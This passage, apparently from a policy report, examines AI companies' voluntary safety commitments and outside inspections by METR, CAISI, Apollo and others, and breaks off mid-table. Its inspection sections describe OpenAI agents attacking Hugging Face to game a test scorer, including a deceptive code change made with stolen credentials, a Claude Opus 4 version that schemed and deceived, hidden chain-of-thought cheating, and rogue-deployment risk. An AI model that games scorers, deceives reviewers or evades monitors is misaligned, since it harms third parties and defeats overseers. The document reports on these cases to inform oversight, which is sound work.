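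The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so journalists and academics checked whether companies kept them. After a year, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found evidence of red-teaming and safety research, but less evidence that the companies shared information or helped outsiders who report problems.

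Wang and colleagues were more systematic. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. The whole team then discussed the scores on which the two disagreed.

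The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 percent.

Eight of the 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, had published evidence of external red-teaming. Microsoft and Amazon were among those that had not. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks in the commitment. They alone also earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed memoranda that let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models directly. All 16 companies had joined the institute's consortium, which was a much easier step.

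Half of the companies scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Wang and colleagues link this to earlier research by Longpre and colleagues, who found that company policies discourage independent testing because researchers fear legal action.

A company could score zero in this study without having broken its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, and the companies had promised to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments. A developer that hired red-teamers without disclosing it would get no credit. Some scores are too generous. Several companies did well on labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

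The vague commitments made scoring difficult too. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent. Wang and colleagues also give two different averages for protecting model weights, 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Giving Palantir, a data analytics company, zero in one calculation and full marks in the other would produce exactly this difference. The inconsistency does not affect the scores on red-teaming.

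It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories scored 69 percent on average, and the next eight about 45 percent. The first group signed slightly earlier, but both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. If so, their high scores mainly reflect what they would have done anyway.

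The companies' own claims are a poor substitute for outside checking. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who find security flaws but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that matches each of its commitments with what it has done, so readers can at least see which claims to check.

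### Government testing and the Seoul commitments

AI developers made their next, more demanding promise in November 2023, at the first international AI safety summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park. Several governments and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed on a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The 29 governments that signed the summit's declaration also called for more transparency from frontier developers and better tools for safety testing.

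Politico reported in April 2024 (*Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball*) that OpenAI and Meta had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their next models before release. Anthropic had released new models in March without pre-release testing by the institute. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to such testing.

The companies had not clearly broken their promise, because the Bletchley plan did not say which models they had to hand over, when, or with how much access. The institute also had no legal power to compel them. But the dispute was over government testing before release, the part of the promise most likely to burden the companies. Such tests can reveal an unannounced product or delay it, while tests after release hardly inconvenience a developer.

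Access improved afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US institute later in 2024, and CAISI's tests have since included unreleased models. The companies delivered much of what Bletchley had seemed to offer, but late and through separate agreements that they could negotiate.

A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The 16 companies that signed there were a more international group than the White House signatories. They included xAI, the French developer Mistral AI, Samsung, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China, as well as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their eight commitments covered managing risks, being accountable for safety and being open with outsiders.

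The Seoul text's commitments on inspection were weak. Companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks, which a company could do by saying that none take part.

In firmer parts of the Seoul commitments, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the limits in its framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether the company would hold back a dangerous model, and the Seoul commitments did not make anyone in particular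 responsible for doing so.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise before Seoul. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The third version, in force since February 24, 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

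The pledge covered what Anthropic would do with its own findings, not whether it would let inspectors in, but it affected how much an inspection could achieve. Under the old policy, an evaluator who showed that the safeguards were inadequate could point to a written promise to stop. Now the company's response to such a finding depends partly on how far ahead of its rivals it is.

The invented example helps explain the change without assuming that anyone was insincere in 2023. A promise that made business sense when a company signed it can stop making sense once its rivals catch up. Suppose a rival now has an equally good model ready to sell, so a delay costs the developer 90 instead of 40. Without a fine, the developer then needs a discount factor above 0.9 to keep its word.

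There is a reasonable defence of what Anthropic did. Karnofsky's case for frequent revision applies to this policy as much as to any other. A company that pauses alone may also hand the lead to a less careful rival, and keeping the promise would then make the world more dangerous. A pledge that has become unworkable also puts pressure on staff to decide that the conditions for a pause have not arisen. If the company openly changes the text instead, outsiders know what it now promises and can object.

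The new policy also gave outsiders more to examine by introducing Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had worked with METR on several reviews of these reports over the previous year. Anthropic could still slow down after dropping the pledge, as it showed by later delaying its next model.

But the defence is stronger evidence that Anthropic was honest than that others could have relied on the pledge. Anthropic decided for itself that the promise no longer served its purpose, and it will also judge whether it has a significant lead. Anyone who joined the company or bought its products because of the old promise had no say. The pledge lasted less than two and a half years, and Anthropic withdrew it without breaking any law. Legislators have good reason to consider this when deciding whether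 to leave a safety measure to voluntary policy.

A company that openly revises a promise deserves more credit if it replaces the promise with something outsiders can check, and Anthropic did this fairly well. A company would deserve still more credit if it first had to get agreement from someone else, such as an independent board or a regulator, because it could then change a promise only if the promise was bad, not just because it was burdensome to keep.

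### What the White House Accord says

The most recent joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump had ordered a voluntary system in June under which the government would scrutinise frontier models before release. To the firm, the one-page Accord appeared to go the other way, towards what Trump called self-policing.

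Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists six executives who signed the accord with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Their companies do not include Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both in 2023 and at Seoul.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the wording. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

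1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cyber security, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team to make sure the controls work and to fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended".
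4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the arrangements and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The third layer is a promise of inspection, more definite than the 2023 promise of external red-teaming. It covers training as well as finished models, so an auditor could look at the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But the company writes its own controls, and the auditor judges whether they work "as intended". A developer with lax controls could pass if they worked as designed.

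The Accord also lets the companies choose their auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the company does not have to publish their findings. Zuckerberg said the aim was to give Americans and customers confidence that the technology works as the companies intend, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The public will find it hard to gain that confidence if the companies do not publish the reports.

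The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) points out that the original text also had no firm deadlines, and that it was unclear what would happen to a company that did not comply. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Zuckerberg described it more modestly as "a start".

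After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future promises be precise, suit the companies making them, and let the public verify what the companies do. The Accord does somewhat better on the first two. It is more precise because an auditor, an internal team and a board committee are easier to identify than "external red-teaming". It also suits its signatories better because they all develop AI models, which was not true of every company asked to protect its model weights in 2023. But the administration repeated the earlier mistake of not providing for public verification.

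### What the signatories have done since

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. By mid-October, it had adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

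The companies got their first deadlines on December 3, when officials met representatives of all six. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account of what they agreed:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor. It will also announce how it plans to monitor its models and stop them from getting into systems in unexpected ways. The News International adds that the companies must draft plans for cyber security and biosecurity by the same date.
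- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for its controls. It "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by then to review whether it is complying with the Accord.

These dates make the Accord easier to enforce through embarrassment, because outsiders are more likely to notice a broken promise, but they do not add a fine. Anyone will be able to ask for the name of a company's auditor in January, which is the first point at which a company could be called late in hiring one. The dates also require little, since a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined a single model, and its own board committee will judge whether it has complied.

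Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the most visible steps. The table shows the signatories' scores on the 2023 commitments and what they had announced by early December 2026.

| Signatory | Score on the 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Outside inspection since the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Gave a METR team employee-level access; is working with SecureBio and Accenture |
| OpenAI | 83% | Signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
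| Google | 77% | Agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 |
| Meta | 67% | Agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 |
| Nvidia | 50% | Agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | Did not sign in 2023 | Agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 |

Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to the December deadline. The White House's account of the meeting, as CNA reported it, does not name an auditor for any company. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI may have hired one or begun looking without saying so, because the Accord does not require them to announce it. Google DeepMind's and xAI's testing agreements with CAISI came before the Accord and involve the government instead of an independent auditor. It would be unfair to say that any of the four has broken a promise before the deadline.

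By October 15, about a month after Amodei's promise, Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* noted that month that OpenAI had promised a similar approach. OpenAI signed its agreements in November. Reuters had reported that, in negotiations, both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

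The Accord probably did little to bring about these steps. Anthropic cites it as one of two promises behind its arrangement with METR, but Amodei had made the other promise more than two weeks before the White House lunch, and Altman had already pledged to match it. The four companies that had made no such pledge are a better test of the Accord.

Some critics doubt that even Anthropic's arrangement is a meaningful check. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it inspects. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

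Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement, and six people cannot watch a whole frontier developer. But METR plans to publish its assessments, so if Anthropic sent the team home, staff, customers and journalists would notice and ask why. Nobody yet knows how much that would hurt Anthropic compared with delaying a valuable model. By early December METR's team had been inside the company for about seven weeks, and pretraining of the next model had not yet begun.

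## What voluntary inspections have found and changed

Outside inspections have led frontier developers to fix flaws and correct claims about their models. They have also made public information that would not otherwise have been known. Cases where an inspection stopped or delayed a release are much harder to find.

### Repairs

In July 2025, a team from CAISI, the US testing office, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, later attacked the released version, and found two new flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could in some circumstances have used them to control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

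CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. CAISI's team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The UK's AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI for longer, from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. It tried to get past the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people misuse biology. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some refusals removed, and the private reasoning of the AI models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so the testers could keep going. The two teams met about once a week. When the institute found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard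 and the institute attacked it again.

The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining the models that flag dangerous material. OpenAI doesn't say how long these repairs took. The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, an attacker would have needed sophisticated techniques and would probably have set off enough alarms to get banned.

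Almost all of these details come from OpenAI, which decided what examples to publish. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, confirmed that the work had led to "concrete security improvements" at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UK institute welcomed the companies' accounts. Both agencies referred readers to the companies' posts for details, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the reported flaws OpenAI fixed.

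These repairs also took OpenAI little effort compared with their benefit. A company has good reason to fix a flaw that could let strangers take over its customers' computers, and a fix that takes a day does not delay a product. The results are therefore good evidence that government testers can find flaws the developer missed, but weak evidence about what a developer does when a fix would be expensive or delay a product. According to METR's *Updates*, its tests of the systems that monitor internal agents at Anthropic and OpenAI also found new weaknesses.

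### Corrected claims

Anthropic has asked METR to check several of its written arguments that its models pose little risk. The first was Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company defined sabotage as a misaligned model acting on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by spoiling safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. It judged the risk to be very low but not negligible.

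A small METR team began work on August 20, 2025, and published its findings on October 28 in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic showed the team an unredacted draft, a critique by its own staff and samples of data from its tests. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions its conclusions would depend on, and asked it to confirm or deny each one. To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses. It managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency.

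METR asked whether training had put pressure on the models' chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and anyone who monitors its chain of thought loses that evidence. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible, apparently unaware that the answer was doubtful. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

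METR's earlier draft listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic changed more than this drop suggests, because some of the issues in the final version were new. METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without reasoning about them in its notes. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

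METR reached a similar verdict in March 2026 on Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR doubted that the company's tests for misalignment were sensitive enough, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. It still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

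The next review was harsher. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was that this was unlikely, defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

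Five participants at first gave a more worrying answer, but after following up with them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it redacted nothing.

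METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on the absence of public reports of the model automating a key field of research, in accepting that the risk was very low. It also pointed out a gap in the argument. If AI did all the engineering and experiments while humans only chose the direction, METR said, AI research could speed up enormously before any model fully replaced the researchers.

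In October and November, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the October review questioned the methodology but affirmed that risk is low. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could also have asked for an outside review of the report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

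The reviews give some reason to doubt that METR would always approve a company's conclusion and object only to the details, because few companies would want an inspector to announce that their main evidence was inadequate. METR also explained why it agreed with the conclusion, so readers can decide whether weeks of harmless public use justify its agreement. But this evidence only covers how people had used the models so far, so it is less reassuring about a model that might behave well until it had a better opportunity to misbehave.

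### Public knowledge

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside several developers could start a rogue deployment, which is a group of agents that runs autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. METR chose this question itself, whereas a review of a company's argument starts from what the company chose to write.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chain of thought. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR asked whether the companies' AI agents had the means to do harm, any motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not make one highly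 robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected the risk to grow substantially in the coming months.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than four months after the assessment period ended. OpenAI had started those agents, so the attack does not neatly fit METR's definition, but the agents organised themselves without permission. METR had warned the public about this kind of danger in May, after testing models that only the companies' staff could use.

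The companies accepted more openness than in earlier arrangements, within limits. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which unpublished facts about itself METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits. A company could withdraw until it approved the disclosures, and METR would not reveal the withdrawal. METR said that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

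This makes the report much more useful for judging the industry than for judging a particular company. A customer cannot use it to avoid the developer with the weakest safeguards, so it puts little pressure on that developer to improve.

Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and G42 did not take part, although METR lists all four as having published frontier safety policies. No Chinese developer took part either. Because a company could leave without any public notice, outsiders cannot tell whether any of these declined, dropped out or were never invited. xAI has, however, provided METR with access and free use of models, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

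Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it saw. METR's researchers had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases.

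METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores showed a 1.9-fold acceleration (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

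The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this figure very little weight because it came from quick polls on Slack, and because making each person faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than replacing them, which is the possibility METR had said Anthropic's February report overlooked.

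Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, and nobody outside the company could have made that correction from public data. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

But readers have to take much of it on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He added that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his.

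The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for slower progress. It may also have been welcome, since Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against that policy.

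### The Hugging Face investigation

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the July 2026 break-in. This began as a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the data behind earlier drafts of their report had gaps. METR took no payment, as usual, though OpenAI covered the cost of the AI models the team used to read the records.

OpenAI had given all or nearly all of the agents involved tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through a particular flaw. The investigators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be broken into that way. Many agents seem to have believed that an automated scorer would reject even a correct answer if they found it another way. Their reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked and how to satisfy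 it. They rarely seemed to be trying to hide from humans.

Some agents held back. One avoided another agent's activity after deciding it was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to trick people into giving access. The agent that vetoed the plan had already helped with the attack, so it was rejecting only some kinds of wrongdoing.

These findings suggest practical remedies. A developer that believes its agents wanted to escape human control would respond differently from one that finds it gave them impossible tasks and a scorer they could trick. But an agent that attacks another company to pass a test is dangerous whatever its motive.

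The team worked under tight limits. It could examine only what the agents did from July 7 to 13, although their activity had begun earlier and continued afterwards. It had seven agreed questions to answer, and critics complained that these did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also could not run experiments on the main model involved, which one critic said was responsible for 95 percent of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test whether the model would do the same thing in slightly different circumstances.

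The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it had played a small part in the attack. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI that summarised the episode did not make the deception clear. A second AI, checking the summary, suggested that it made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it. The investigators found no evidence that either AI was covering up the behaviour on purpose.

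Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying that the AI's outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The report described AI agents as having much worse judgement than human researchers. The risk of error is greatest where no human checked the original transcript, so a finding about a particular agent whose transcript the team read is more reliable than an estimate of how often something happened across all agents.

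The investigators called their work independent, but they disclosed the restrictions on it and OpenAI's right to redact their report. One critic said no other industry would call such an investigation independent, since the team needs OpenAI's goodwill to be allowed into the next one. The critic praised the investigators and blamed the company for the terms. Others thought the report was far better than having only OpenAI's version, and pointed out that the company had let the team return when its first visit was too short.

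The restrictions weaken some conclusions more than others. The transcripts are direct evidence of what the agents wrote during that week, and OpenAI had little to gain from making the agents look so bad. But the team could not look outside that week, so it cannot reassure anyone about what OpenAI's agents did at other times. METR's president, Chris Painter, later gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate, so the investigation also helped to bring it before legislators.

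### Release decisions

Most of these inspections came too late to delay a release or were not connected to one. Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR finished its first review of the model, and CAISI attacked a version of ChatGPT Agent that customers were already using. METR did not tie the *Frontier Risk Report* to any release, and the Hugging Face investigation began after the damage had occurred.

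The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards before GPT-5 came out, and the company strengthened them in response. In its account, OpenAI does not mention postponing the release. METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and both later went on sale.

The case that comes closest to a developer acting on an inspector's warning is Apollo Research's 2025 test of an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) records that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version that it considered much improved. Apollo's advice may have influenced the improvements, but early versions always need more training, and nothing suggests that Anthropic had planned to sell this one.

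Developers have held models back on their own initiative. Amodei wrote, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyber attacks. He presented this as the company's choice and did not credit an outside inspector. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

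METR's study of Anthropic's research may have contributed to the company's decision to delay pretraining its next model until January. But Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, while METR was still collecting data. The decision also concerned training rather than release.

Some of the influence of inspections is invisible from outside. A company may fix a problem because it knows that an inspector is coming, or delay a launch by a week without telling anyone. One less flattering explanation for the lack of delays is that METR judged the risk low in every review of Anthropic's reports up to October 2026, so the company never had to decide whether to sell a model despite a published warning from its inspector. METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 also rested partly on how the model had behaved since its release, which is evidence an inspector would not have when deciding whether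 to allow a release.

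## Who decides what inspectors may see and publish

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei wanted the evaluators to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Altman offered "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, and the company said a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". The companies and evaluators then had to agree on what these phrases meant in practice.

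OpenAI gave more detail on September 22 in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). She wanted assessors to examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. They would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff have met the conditions it depends on, and whether training rewards models for deception. They would also attack the company's safeguards. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before the assessors published, and it could ask them to redact parts of their reports.

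### The argument over editorial control

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still asking on October 5 for strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic seemed more flexible.

Anthropic replied that this was not an accurate account of all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, as it usually does, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

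Anthropic was openly keeping the right to stop new inspectors from publishing findings. OpenAI's control over publication depends heavily on what it calls confidential. A contract seen by Reuters, of a kind already in use, can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a developer that defines "confidential" broadly enough could block almost any finding.

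The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the embedded teams work. This would have made inspections much less useful, because engineers are unlikely to admit serious doubts while a colleague is listening. Another idea was to bar embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once.

In a public letter in September, evaluators asked for control over their findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters.

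### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. The company cannot veto what the six METR employees working there conclude about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question a redaction publicly as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

METR had worked under weaker terms before. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its February Risk Report but chose not to. When METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

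Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) are off limits to METR. CNA describes the same categories as grounds for redaction and mentions only "certain" details of the architecture. METR can still take the architecture into account in its conclusions if it can see it but not publish it, but it might miss a danger if it cannot see the architecture at all. For example, a model's design can affect whether it reasons in words that people can read or in numbers that they cannot interpret.

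Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR has the highest level of access, with similar publication rights, but can see much more.

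SecureBio is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. So Anthropic has kept Amodei's promise about editorial control in METR's case, but not yet in SecureBio's.

A trial period is reasonable when the company has never seen how an evaluator handles secrets. But SecureBio had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous report. The trial also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, which will decide afterwards whether to offer it better terms.

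A company without a veto over publication can still remove much of what inspectors write. In November, for example, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's study of the company's research.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation has a separate task.

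Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will look for signs of this in training, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of its models, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

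Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Transluce's staff will work on site for six weeks from early December. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as planning a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

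METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted independent experimenters to have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed to a broader assessment of the company's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

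Goodfire will study the inside of models during training. ITPro reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent information about OpenAI.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements that the evaluators have described most fully.

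| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
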